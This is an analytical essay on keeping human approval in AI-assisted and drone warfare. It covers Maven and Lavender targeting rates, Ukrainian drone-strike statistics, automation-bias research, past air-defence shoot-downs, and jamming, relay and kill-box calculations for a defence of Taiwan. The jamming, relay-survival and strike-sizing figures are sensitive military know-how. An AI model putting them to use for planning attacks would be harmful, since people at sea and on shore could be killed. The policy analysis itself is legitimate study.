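Maven was first used heavily in war in 2022, when the corps began passing possible targets to Ukraine. It passed 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project. Even the busiest day averaged only 11 an hour over 24 hours. One American officer described agreeing with the software in a quick rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The targets passed to Ukraine were suggestions, and Ukrainian commanders then decided whether to fire.

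The numbers were much higher in the war with Iran, where American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. CSIS calls that ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace then fell. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), published by the US command that fought the war, counts about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days, an average of 19 an hour. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the rate had settled at 300 to 500 a day, or 13 to 21 an hour. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026).

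The first day is the weakest evidence of how fast people can approve strikes, because planners had presumably chosen many of those targets, such as buildings and missile sites, well before the war. The later figures probably include more targets that moved or that nobody had listed beforehand, but no public count separates these from the preplanned ones. Ships are the closest match to the fleet in the Strait. CENTCOM reported more than 90 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed in 13 days, or about seven a day, while the middle case for Taiwan requires the defenders to disable 200 in a few hours.

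Maven could handle more targets than American forces struck. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day (208 an hour) afterwards. But most of the work of processing a target, such as finding it and fixing its position, comes before approval.

Sources disagree about whether the people who approved the strikes had time to check them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, as saying that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot. CSIS thinks that Maven can speed up decisions without making them worse. Manson agrees that commanders make the final decision, but argues that the preceding steps now move so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check them.

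Neither side has published an error rate, and the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how Maven had performed. According to media reports, the first day's targets included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. If the target list relied on an old record of that building, an approver who checked the coordinates against the same record would have found nothing wrong. More time would have helped only if the approver had used it to find newer information.

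### Twenty seconds per target

The shortest documented approval time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely individual men were to belong to armed groups. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, largely to make sure it was a man, and handled dozens a day. The magazine's sources said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

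The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from a few anonymous officers, and practice may have varied between units.

One person taking 20 seconds per decision and spending 70 per cent of the time on decisions could approve 126 attacks an hour, enough for all the landing craft at one beach. But confirming that a target is male can catch only a small share of mistakes, because a man whom the system has wrongly linked to an armed group also passes. Similarly, an officer who confirmed only that a picture showed a boat would stop an attack on a rock or a buoy, but not one on a fishing boat.

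### Ukraine's drone pilots

Ukraine is the hardest test of the claim that large numbers of strikes rule out human control, because its forces attack far more targets than the Americans did in Iran. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* that video confirmed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025. That averages 94 an hour. Nearly 240,000 of these strikes killed or badly wounded soldiers, 91,000 hit vehicles and 32,000 hit other drones.

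The rate has since more than doubled. The ministry's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) reports over 181,000 hits for May 2026, or 243 an hour, and 93,000 for the first half of June, or 258 an hour. At the May rate, Ukraine's pilots hit as many targets in 50 minutes as the defenders of Taiwan would have to disable in the middle case. This comparison overstates what the drones could do against ships, since one hit can kill a soldier but will rarely stop a ship. But the Ukrainian figure undercounts human decisions, because it leaves out attacks that missed.

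Launches are therefore a better guide to the number of decisions. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or at least 274 an hour. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military* reports that the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's specialist drone branch, flew 402,000 sorties in 100 days of 2025. Nearly half were strikes, and the branch hit 76,859 targets. That is roughly 84 strike sorties an hour and 2.6 for each target hit.

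Ukraine does not appear to publish how many of these targets a pilot chose, but the share is probably very high. A pilot normally flies a first-person-view drone and, even when software guides the last part of the flight, has usually picked the target first. Manson told Jon Bateman that drones that find and attack targets by themselves are much harder to build than the kind Ukraine uses (Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*).

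Ukraine needs many people to carry out its drone strikes. Drone operators interviewed for Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* put the number of active pilots at 25,000 to 40,000. If that range held in May 2026, pilots averaged 4.5 to 7 confirmed hits each that month. A pilot who launched three drones for every hit would have averaged at most one attack decision a day. Each pilot also needs others to prepare the drones, scout for targets and keep the radio working.

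*Supporting and integrating Ukraine’s unmanned systems training into Europe’s Security Architecture* (Gill and Matlack, 2026) describes how Ukraine's armed forces, industry and civil society together trained tens of thousands of drone operators in four years of full-scale war. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that the Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5 per cent of the country's armed forces and that their commander, Robert Brovdi, plans to raise the share of drone units to 5 per cent. They already fly about 5,000 sorties a day, according to prm.ua's *Over the course of the year unmanned systems struck 350,000 enemy targets* (2026).

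The two armies that launch the most drones, Ukraine's and Russia's, both seem to have met the demand largely by adding people. Brovdi estimated that Russia's drone units grew from 86,000 people to 114,000 in the first four months of 2026, though he warned that some of the figures might be inflated (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*).

The table compares these averages with the American goal. None of the figures is a measured rate of approvals.

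| Case | Average per hour | What the figure counts | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's busiest day for Ukraine | 11 | Possible targets passed on | American analysts, then Ukrainian commanders |
| Iran, first 13 days | 19 | Targets struck | American commanders |
| Iran, first day | 42 | Targets struck, many probably chosen earlier | American commanders |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 94 | Confirmed drone hits | Mostly pilots and their commanders |
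| Ukraine, May 2026 | 243 | Confirmed drone hits | Mostly pilots and their commanders |
| US Army goal | 1,000 | Targets chosen or dismissed | A unit's targeting staff |

The number of strikes alone doesn't rule out human control if every drone has a pilot. Covering Taiwan's 14 landing beaches would take 2,100 pilots, only 5 to 8 per cent as many as Ukraine has. Each pilot would make just two attack decisions in a ten-minute run, but would have a lot of flying to do.

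The war in Ukraine has not tested drone crews against the timing of a landing. Targets there appear along a very long front at all hours, and a crew that misses one can usually wait for another. Off a Taiwanese beach, 20 landing craft would appear at once and reach the shore in ten minutes. The war also provides little evidence about long-range drones without a pilot, which would carry out most of the strikes in the outer layer.

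It also provides little information about mistakes. According to the ministry's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026), crews upload video of each hit to a battlefield system called DELTA, and a government fund verifies it. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment. Because the fund checks the video after the strike, it can catch false claims but can't prevent a strike on the wrong target.

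### Accepting the machine's suggestion

People often accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, which psychologists call automation bias. For strike approvals, how often people accept suggestions without proper checks matters more than how well they normally recognise ships, because an approver helps only by disagreeing with the machine when it is wrong.

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where specialists also judge images that software has already labelled. In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and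 the most experienced 46 per cent.

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a smaller effect in a slower task. In the trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a course in using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. Half received advice with errors planted in some of the cases, and they scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the rest. Training evidently didn't remove the problem, though the doctors had far more time to think than an approver on a beach would have.

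In two experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated the decision to fire. Volunteers briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance. Volunteers in a laboratory have less at stake than officers, but the experiments show that people can defer to a machine that has given them no reason to trust it.

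In a study published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew the most were less prone to do so. An army that trained approvers in a hurry might therefore produce many who rely on AI too much.

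During one American raid, an early version of Maven detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, according to Kraus. But more than half of its detections in that period were wrong. In later tests that Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's analysts. Those tests predate much of the recent progress in AI, so current software may well do better.

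Ships are still hard to identify from a drone. Bateman and Manson discuss an American effort to train drones on images of Chinese vessels. The software could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time. American planners have told Manson that this may be good enough in wartime, if commercial ships have had time to leave and everything in a given stretch of sea is presumably hostile. That depends on how many other vessels remain, which could be 1,000 in the middle case.

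### Two aircraft shot down by mistake

Air defence crews have worked with automatic target identification for decades. Two of their mistakes show how time pressure can make human checks fail in opposite ways.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked the communications that would have given them a wider view of the air traffic, so the person who approved the shot had little to check the software's classification against.

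In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, after members of the crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the plane took off from Bandar Abbas. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system recorded it climbing. The captain gave the order to fire about seven minutes after take-off. The officers had several minutes and correct data, but their expectation of an attack affected how they read the data.

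Such mistakes still happen with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 fighter for an incoming missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived.

All three crews thought they were under attack, so waiting seemed likely to kill them. An officer approving strikes on an invasion fleet would usually be in less immediate danger. If that officer hesitates, the defence loses a chance to hit one ship, but another drone may reach it later. The Tornado case is still a warning about the 60-second column of the staffing table, because a minute is enough to look at a picture but not to get information the approver doesn't already have.

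### What a human check saves

A small example shows what a check can achieve. Suppose there are 200 targets and 50 other vessels, and a classifier, software that sorts what a sensor sees, flags vessels for attack. It flags every target and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. A person then reviews every flag and catches half of the errors. The number of vessels that the check spares is

other vessels × share wrongly flagged × share of those caught

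50 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.25

The check reduces the average number of wrong vessels the defenders attack from 2.5 to 1.25. At eight drones per fishing boat, it also saves ten drones.

The person has to review 202.5 flags to achieve this. At 30 seconds each, that takes 101 minutes, or 81 minutes for every vessel spared. If the fleet crosses the outer layer in 1.44 hours, two approvers can do the job at 70 per cent utilisation. This is a small burden, provided the link works and a short wait doesn't let the target escape.

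The check's value rises quickly with the number of other vessels and the classifier's error rate. The table still assumes 200 targets, 30 seconds per flag and a person who catches half of the errors.

| Other vessels | Share wrongly flagged | Wrong attacks without a check | Wrong attacks with a check | Total checking time | Time per vessel spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 101 minutes | 81 minutes |
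| 50 | 20% | 10 | 5 | 105 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 25 | 125 minutes | 5 minutes |

In the middle case, with 1,000 other vessels present, the check prevents strikes on 25 of them and takes only 24 minutes more work than in nearly empty water. A commander short of approvers should therefore put them where fishing boats and merchant ships are most common.

Catching half of the errors may be optimistic, since even the most experienced radiologists caught slightly fewer. If approvers caught only 20 per cent, like the least experienced, the check in the first row would still take 101 minutes but would spare only half a vessel. Rare errors are also harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that people searching images for an object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half of the images contained it, but 30 per cent of the time when only 1 per cent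 did. Errors in the first row are about that rare, with roughly one flag in 81 wrong.

Approvers will also refuse some real targets. If they refused one in 160, they would let 1.25 targets through, the same as the number of vessels they correctly spared. The two mistakes aren't equally bad. A wrongly attacked boat may carry a family or be an empty decoy, and a target that escapes may carry 40 soldiers or several hundred. But a commander has to count both to judge the approval step fairly, because counting only wrongful attacks would overstate its value and counting only escaped targets would soon lead to its abolition.

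A check becomes a formality when the approver would say yes whatever the picture showed. This can happen because the approver has no time to look, the picture contains nothing that could change the answer, or the approver has learned that refusals cause trouble. The check still takes time, but the number of wrong attacks stays at 2.5.

This would be hard to detect from the records. In the first row, an approver who catches half of the errors refuses about one flag in 160, so over a whole crossing a careful officer and one who accepts everything might differ by a single refusal. Airport security services face the same difficulty and insert false images of weapons into the X-rays to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could similarly mix known fishing boats into the requests during exercises.

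### How long an approver needs

The evidence best supports the staffing table's row for one beach, with one approval per craft and about 60 seconds per decision. That row requires three approvers, or four if all 20 craft appear together. Sixty seconds is close to the 50 seconds per decision that a 20-person cell would have under the Army's goal, and three times as long as the reported Lavender checks. Near the beach, the approver can also see from a picture what kind of vessel the craft is. The 60-second figure is still a judgement, because nobody has published a test of officers doing this job.

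Approving strikes by raid is easier, since one officer has eight minutes for each decision. Approving every weapon in the mixed raids requires 1,000 approvals an hour, which happens to be the Army's goal. No unit is publicly known to have reached that rate, so a planner shouldn't rely on it.

Ukraine's experience somewhat supports approving every drone at the beach, but only if the pilots give the approvals themselves. The Ukrainian record has no example of a separate staff, here 43 people, approving drones that others are already steering at visible craft. If each decision took ten seconds, the staff would need only eight people, but the evidence on automation bias gives little reason to think they would catch many mistakes.

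## Jamming, distance and approvals that cannot reach the weapon

An approver who can decide in 60 seconds is useful only if the request reaches the approver and the answer reaches the weapon in time. Approving an attack on a particular ship requires a picture of the ship, a link that carries the picture to the approver, an approver who is alive and at work, and a link that carries the answer to the weapon. If each of the four worked 80 per cent of the time, independently, all four would work together 41 per cent of the time. Of 1,400 requests an hour from drones over the outer layer, about 570 would get an answer. Real failures would come in clusters, because one jammer or one bombed headquarters can stop hundreds of requests at once.

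Approving a raid before launch is much easier, because an officer can do it by telephone or courier and needs no link to the drones in flight. The difficulty is with ships that the drones have not yet found.

### How the chain breaks

The picture can be obscured or misleading even when the radio link works perfectly. Fog and smoke hide ships, and Pettyjohn and Campbell expect militia boats to give off false heat and radio signals.

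A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a link uses, and the link fails when the noise at the receiver is too strong compared with the signal. Both weaken with the square of the distance, so for transmitters of equal power

noise ÷ signal at the drone = (distance to the shore transmitter ÷ distance to the jammer)²

If the link fails when this ratio reaches nine, a drone flying towards a ship with a jammer loses its link three-quarters of the way there. If the ship is 80 km out, a drone at 180 km/h flies the last 20 km, nearly seven minutes, without a link. If the target is a landing craft 5 km out, a first-person-view drone at 150 km/h has no link for only the last half-minute. Warships can carry much stronger transmitters, and one with 100 times the power would cut the link on the 80 km flight when the drone was just 18 km from shore. Directional antennas and frequency-hopping radios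 would help the defenders, so this calculation illustrates the effect of distance but does not predict how a real radio would perform.

A ship can jam the officer's answer more easily than the picture the drone sends. Its jammer is close to the drone, which receives the answer, but far from the ground station, which receives the picture. An officer might therefore see a ship on the screen but be unable to tell the drone to attack it.

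Radio also needs a clear line between the antennas, and the curve of the Earth gets in the way. With heights in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres is about

4.12 × (√height of one antenna + √height of the other)

An antenna on a 30-metre roof can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from 64 km away, but a drone boat with a one-metre antenna from only 27 km. A relay drone 1,000 metres above the coast could reach the boat at 134 km, well past the outer layer. Relay drones are therefore an easy way to extend control beyond the horizon, at least until the PLA shoots them down.

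Satellite links also work beyond the horizon, but Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the PLA to attack Taiwan's at the start of a conflict. The company that runs a link can also switch it off. In February 2026 Starlink disabled thousands of smuggled and stolen terminals, some of which Russia had used to control attack drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. DroneXL (2026) reported that Russian operators who lost the connection had to come into the open to get a signal, climbing trees or fixing equipment to lamp posts.

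Cuts to Taiwan's undersea cables matter most if the approver is abroad, because those cables would carry requests to an American headquarters. An officer in Taiwan could use fibre buried on the island, which jamming does not affect, but a bomb can cut the fibre or destroy the headquarters it connects to. Approvers close to the launch crews would depend on shorter lines.

### How far the ship moves

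The Shahed-136, the model for the long-range drones in the Hellscape plan, flies at roughly 180 km/h, according to published estimates. This is consistent with Ukraine's having shot down thousands of the Russian version with an interceptor whose top speed is 175 mph (282 km/h). The table shows how far a target moving at 15 knots travels during a weapon's flight. The speeds for the jet drone and the Harpoon are round-number assumptions.

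| Weapon and length of flight | Speed | Flight time | Distance the target moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone, 80 km | 180 km/h | 27 minutes | 12 km |
| Same drone, indirect route of 300 km | 180 km/h | 100 minutes | 46 km |
| Jet-powered drone, 80 km | 500 km/h | 10 minutes | 4.4 km |
| Harpoon missile, 80 km | 850 km/h | 6 minutes | 2.6 km |
| One-way attack drone, 20 km | 180 km/h | 7 minutes | 3.1 km |
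| First-person-view drone, 5 km | 150 km/h | 2 minutes | 0.9 km |

After 27 minutes, a ship that an officer picked at launch could be anywhere in a circle of about 480 square kilometres. If the 1,450 vessels in the middle case were spread evenly over 3,000 square kilometres, the circle would hold about 230 of them. If the defenders can predict the ship's heading to within 10 degrees and its speed to within one knot, the drone can aim ahead of it, and the search area shrinks to about seven square kilometres, with three or four vessels in it.

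An approval to attack one ship could therefore still be valid when the drone arrives if the fleet sailed steadily on, but the first attacks are meant to scatter the fleet. After that, either the drone has to stay in contact with its operator until it finds the ship, or it has to choose a target itself. Software that recognised the approved ship would be a third possibility, though the software in the American attempts described earlier could identify a Chinese destroyer only some of the time.

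### Links that have held in Ukraine

The best evidence that long-range links can work comes from Russia, which has fitted Geran drones with cameras and mesh modems, radios that pass data from drone to drone and reroute it when a drone drops out. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* reports that in December 2025 one of these drones hit a moving train about 80 km from the Belarusian border. Another hit a Turkish cargo ship, the *Cenk T*, near Odesa, about 70 km from Russian-held territory.

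Militarnyi's *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (2026), citing the Kyiv research group KI Insights, reports that Russia can keep stable control of drones up to 150–175 km from the farthest ground station, about twice the range documented in 2025. That is enough to cover the whole outer layer from Taiwan's coast.

This comparison overstates Taiwan's chances, however. Trains follow fixed tracks, and the *Cenk T* was in port. Militarnyi notes that the video is delayed, which matters little to Russia because it mainly attacks stationary targets. The longer range also depends on new radio towers, which Taiwan would have to protect from Chinese missiles. Luftlage is unsure how well the mesh links resist jamming, and none of these reports gives the share of drones that lost contact.

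Mesh networks can survive heavy losses. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) claims that they keep control even when 80 per cent of the drones are shot down. That is plausible if there are enough drones. Suppose an 80 km link needs relays at 20, 40 and 60 km, and each relay drone has a 20 per cent chance of surviving. With one drone at each point, the link has a less than 1 per cent chance of holding. With 15 at each point, or 45 in all, the chance is about 90 per cent. A raid of 100 drones could act as its own relay chain, but the drones would have to spread out along the route, which would make them less likely to overwhelm a ship's defences than if they arrived together.

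Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming altogether. Each drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the picture and the pilot's commands. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The shift is good evidence that fibre works, and it also suggests that many radio links had failed.

The fibre is now long enough for the outer layer. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) describes a 100 km reel on sale in Russia for about US$4,500. But a heavier reel makes the drone slower and less agile and leaves less room for explosives, and the sale of a reel does not show that a drone can hit a ship 100 km away. UNITED24 Media had earlier recorded ranges of up to 40–50 km.

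Fibre-optic drones are less reliable over water. Korabelov.info's *Water Is No Longer an Obstacle* (2026) quotes Vitaliy Kim, the governor of Ukraine's Mykolaiv region, as saying that Russian fibre-optic drones with a range of 27 km could cross the Dnipro-Buh estuary. Kim called them unstable over water and mentioned one recorded case, in calm weather. Taifun's *Fiber-Optic Drones* warns that wind affects the line and that pilots near water must control its tension and avoid sudden manoeuvres. The Strait is less sheltered than an estuary.

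Ukraine has tried using boats to carry fibre-optic drones closer to their targets. UNITED24 Media's *Video Reveals Ukrainian Autonomous Sea Drone Equipped With Jam-Proof FPVs* describes a captured drone boat with four of them on board. The fibre protects only the link between the boat and its drones, so a pilot on land still needs a radio or satellite link to the boat.

### What Chinese writers propose

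Official Chinese sources mock Hellscape. The defence ministry's spokesman said that its American advocates should prepare to "burn in hell", and the PLA's main media outlet predicted that Taiwan's defenders would be dead before American help arrived. Easton finds that many Chinese military experts nonetheless take the idea seriously. They recommend laser weapons on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines.

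Attacks on supply lines would hurt Paparo's version of the plan more than one that relies on drones already in Taiwan. Better electronic warfare would hurt both, but mainly the drones that need human approval. *Rethinking Denial* (Rinaldi and Vartanian 2025), a study for the US Army War College, points out that jamming becomes much less effective as drones depend less on outside signals. Greater PLA investment in jamming would therefore give the defenders a stronger reason to let weapons choose their own targets.

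Lasers work against both kinds of drone. A weak beam can blind the camera, which would leave the approver without a picture and the drone without terminal guidance. A stronger beam burns through the drone's body. Chinese analysts estimate that a shot costs about one dollar. In a 2022 test, three truck-mounted lasers and a radar worked well against six small drones at 1.8 to 3 km.

A raid of six drones is small. A drone at 180 km/h covers 3 km in a minute, so a laser that opened fire at that distance and needed five seconds per drone would stop 12 before the rest of a simultaneous raid arrived. Several ships with lasers could stop much of a 100-drone raid if smoke, spray or fog did not block the beams. Rinaldi and Vartanian think that lasers of 50 to 100 kilowatts could seriously threaten the Hellscape plan if the PLA fields them within five to ten years. For now the PLA relies more on guns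 and missiles, and its anti-aircraft guns stopped only 40 per cent of the drones in one 2024 exercise.

### The outer layer

Between 80 and 40 km from Taiwan, the communications link to the drones limits strikes much more than the number of decisions approvers must make. If every working drone could send a picture, 17 approvers could handle 1,400 requests an hour at 30 seconds per request. The Hellscape plan has its weapons attack any ship they meet instead of waiting for approval, because Pettyjohn and Campbell don't count on long-range links.

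Giving up on human approval may be premature, because approving a target requires far less communication than steering a drone. If each of the 1,400 drones sent five minutes of live video at two megabits per second, the network would have to carry an average of about 230 megabits per second over an hour. If each sent one 50-kilobyte photograph instead, the average would be 0.16 megabits per second. The link would have to work only for the few seconds it takes to send the photograph, and again to receive the answer. A drone that photographed a ship from 5 km away would reach it in 100 seconds, so a 60-second decision would leave 40 seconds to spare.

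The defenders must also decide in advance what a drone does when it receives no answer. If it ditches in the sea, they lose a drone for every failed link. If the chain works 41 per cent of the time, disabling 100 ships would then take about 9,800 drones instead of 4,000.

Approvals could still save drones in crowded water. In the middle case, defenders who attack everything need 29,000 drones to disable 725 vessels. If approvers identified the transports perfectly, and a refused drone could always find another ship, the defenders would need to disable only 200 vessels, which would take about 19,500 drones even with a link this poor. Under those assumptions, approvals would save drones if the chain worked more than 28 per cent of the time. Real approvers would do worse, and the extra searching would give the fleet more time to shoot down drones. Taiwan should still test such links before deciding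 to plan without them.

The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* agrees with Pettyjohn and Campbell about communications but is less confident about the weapons. It argues that American forces need fully autonomous weapons because jamming will make human control impossible, and says those weapons are at least five years from being ready. Its account of the Replicator programme ends in December 2024, so they would be ready in about 2030 at the earliest. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider the technology neither exotic nor especially complex.

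The two estimates are for different weapons. The Belfer Center's is for weapons that can apply the law of armed conflict and rules of engagement by themselves. A drone that attacks any ship in a set area only has to find one, which makes it much easier to build, whether or not the law allows its use. AI has also improved so much since 2024 that the five-year estimate may be too long, although better software still needs pictures of Chinese ships for training.

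Underwater drones have the worst communication links. Radio waves fade within metres in seawater. Sound travels much farther, but it carries little data and takes 53 seconds to cover 80 km. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect small underwater scouts to send short bursts with the time and the fleet's position and direction. That could help an officer decide when to approve a raid, but it would not show which ship a drone on the seabed was about to attack. The armed drones would select their own targets, for example by matching a ship's sound or magnetic field to a stored pattern. People therefore have to make their decisions before these weapons go to sea, even if there are only a few to make.

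### From 40 to 5 km

In the middle layer, the link is still a tighter limit than approval, but by a smaller margin. Landing craft that leave their ships 20 km out take 32 minutes to come within 5 km of the beach. If each of the 20 craft in a wave needs one approval, that is 37 approvals an hour, which a single approver can give at 60 seconds each. Even if every drone needed its own approval, with salvos of 15, 14 approvers would be enough.

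The defenders also have more ways to see the landing craft. From a 30-metre rooftop, the horizon at sea is almost 20 km away, so in clear weather they could watch the craft through a good camera for most of the approach. A drone takes seven minutes to fly 20 km, and a craft moves about 3 km in that time. An operator can follow the craft on the camera and correct the drone's course for as long as the link to the drone lasts.

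Fibre could replace the radio here. The 27 km range in Kim's account would cover most of the layer, and a fibre is most likely to survive in the calm water that landing craft need. If the PLA waited for rougher seas to break the fibre, it would put its own craft at risk. But nobody appears to have published a test of hundreds of fibre-optic drones flying over the sea together with their lines crossing. Taiwan could run one cheaply, since 10 km of fibre for each of 300 drones would cost about US$135,000 at the price Safronov gives.

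### The last 5 km and the beach

Close to shore, the number of decisions limits the defenders more than jamming or distance does. They can see the craft, and the approver's answer has only a short distance to travel. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the PLA's long-range jammers to be out of range, leaving smaller ones on the landing force. But all 20 craft may need a decision within the same few minutes. As calculated earlier, that takes four approvers if each craft needs one approval, or 60 if each drone does.

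Simple terminal guidance deals with the jamming that remains. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software keeps steering towards that patch of the picture if the link fails. Ukrainian companies call this pixel lock. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from a craft needs another 12 seconds to reach it. The craft moves about 93 metres in that time, so a drone that just kept flying straight would miss.

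The software tracks shapes and contrast and does not have to recognize a landing craft. Spray, smoke or a sharp turn could make it lose the target or follow the wrong object. The pilot also can no longer call off the attack, which could waste a drone if another had just disabled the craft. But a person has already looked at that craft and chosen it, and there is little time to change that decision in 12 seconds.

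Pettyjohn and Campbell propose using wire-controlled drones, alongside ones with terminal guidance, against craft that are sitting still on the beach to unload. The fibre is short there and crosses little water. At that stage, neither the link nor the number of approvals should limit the defenders much, provided enough pilots are still alive to fly the drones.

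## Approving attacks in advance: forms, law and positions

If a drone can't receive a human decision in flight, somebody has to decide before launch what it may attack. That approval can range from a single ship to anything afloat. The table lists forms of approval from strictest to loosest.

| Form | What a person decides | What a person can still stop | Mistakes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Whether to attack this vessel | Attacks not yet approved, and others while the link lasts | The approver misreads the picture |
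| Approval of each salvo | Whether to send this group of weapons, and towards which vessel or fleet | The next salvo | Some weapons hit a neighbouring vessel |
| Automatic attack with a human veto | Which attacks to forbid | Any attack the person spots in time | A veto comes too late or never arrives |
| Kill box | The area, the hours and the type of ship | Launches into the box, but not weapons out of contact | A protected vessel sails in or resembles the permitted type |
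| Standing order to attack any vessel | When to issue and withdraw the order | Later launches | Weapons hit neutral ships, hospital ships or friendly boats anywhere in reach |

### Vetoes, kill boxes and recall

If the link is broken, a drone that needs approval does not attack, but a drone subject only to a veto does. Suppose 1,400 drones over the outer layer have each found a vessel, and 5 per cent of those vessels are wrong targets. The link works 41 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, and approvers catch half the wrong targets they see. If each drone needs approval, about 545 correct attacks and 14 wrong ones go ahead. With a veto, all 1,330 correct attacks go ahead, along with about 56 wrong ones. With no human check, all 70 wrong attacks go ahead.

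A veto is therefore better than no check, as long as officers seldom forbid a correct attack. Choosing between a veto and approval is harder, because a veto allows nearly 800 more correct attacks but also about 40 more wrong ones.

A kill box endangers every vessel inside it at the start and every vessel that sails in before it expires. If other vessels are spread evenly, with *d* of them per square kilometre, and move in random directions at *v* km/h, then a box with area *A* and perimeter *P* that stays open for *h* hours contains at some point

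vessels exposed = *d* × (*A* + *v* × *P* × *h* ÷ π)

In the middle case, 1,000 other vessels are spread over 3,000 square kilometres, or one for every three. If they move at 10 km/h, a box 20 km on each side contains 133 of them when it opens. The total exposed rises to 218 over one hour and 388 over three. A box 10 km on each side contains only 33 at first, but exposes 161 over three hours, so a small box loses much of its advantage if it stays open. A small box also requires better information, because a fleet moving at 15 knots crosses 10 km in 22 minutes.

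Limiting attacks within the box to one type of ship can help more than shrinking the box. Drones that ignored vessels shorter than 60 metres would spare almost every fishing boat, if their sensors could measure length well enough. In the high case, though, the limit would also spare the fishing boats that carry 84,000 of the 150,000 soldiers.

Under all the looser forms of approval, commanders have limited ability to recall drones after launch. With a mixed raid every eight or nine minutes and a 27-minute flight, about 300 drones would be in the air at any moment. If the fleet turned back or the governments agreed a ceasefire, a commander could keep the next raid on the ground but could not recall drones that had lost contact. A timer that made each drone ditch when its approval expired would at least limit the damage.

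The standing order has a precedent in the US Navy's order of 7 December 1941 for unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Submarine captains under that order could still look at a ship through the periscope before firing. Under a similar order for drones, only the drone's software could check the target before the strike, and only if it could tell one ship from another.

### Mines and automatic guns

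Minelayers have long approved attacks on ships they would never see. The Hague Convention of 1907 on mines requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and governments to warn shipping of the danger as soon as military needs permit. When the United States mined the approaches to Haiphong in May 1972, President Nixon announced the mining, and the mines stayed inactive for three daylight periods so that foreign ships could leave. The approval came days before any mine could explode, but captains knew where the danger was and when it would begin.

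The armed underwater drones in the Hellscape plan are similar to mines, but flying drones are much less so. A mine that reacts to ships within 50 metres covers less than a hundredth of a square kilometre. A drone flying at 180 km/h with a sensor that covers 5 km to each side searches 1,800 square kilometres in an hour, so a neutral captain can avoid it only by staying out of the whole box.

The drone also has to stay inside the box, which is difficult without satellite navigation. If its position estimate drifted by 1 per cent of the distance flown, it would be off by 3 km after 300 km, so defenders would have to warn ships away from a margin around the box as well. Drones are safer than mines in one respect, because they run out of fuel within hours, while a mine can sink a fishing boat years after the war.

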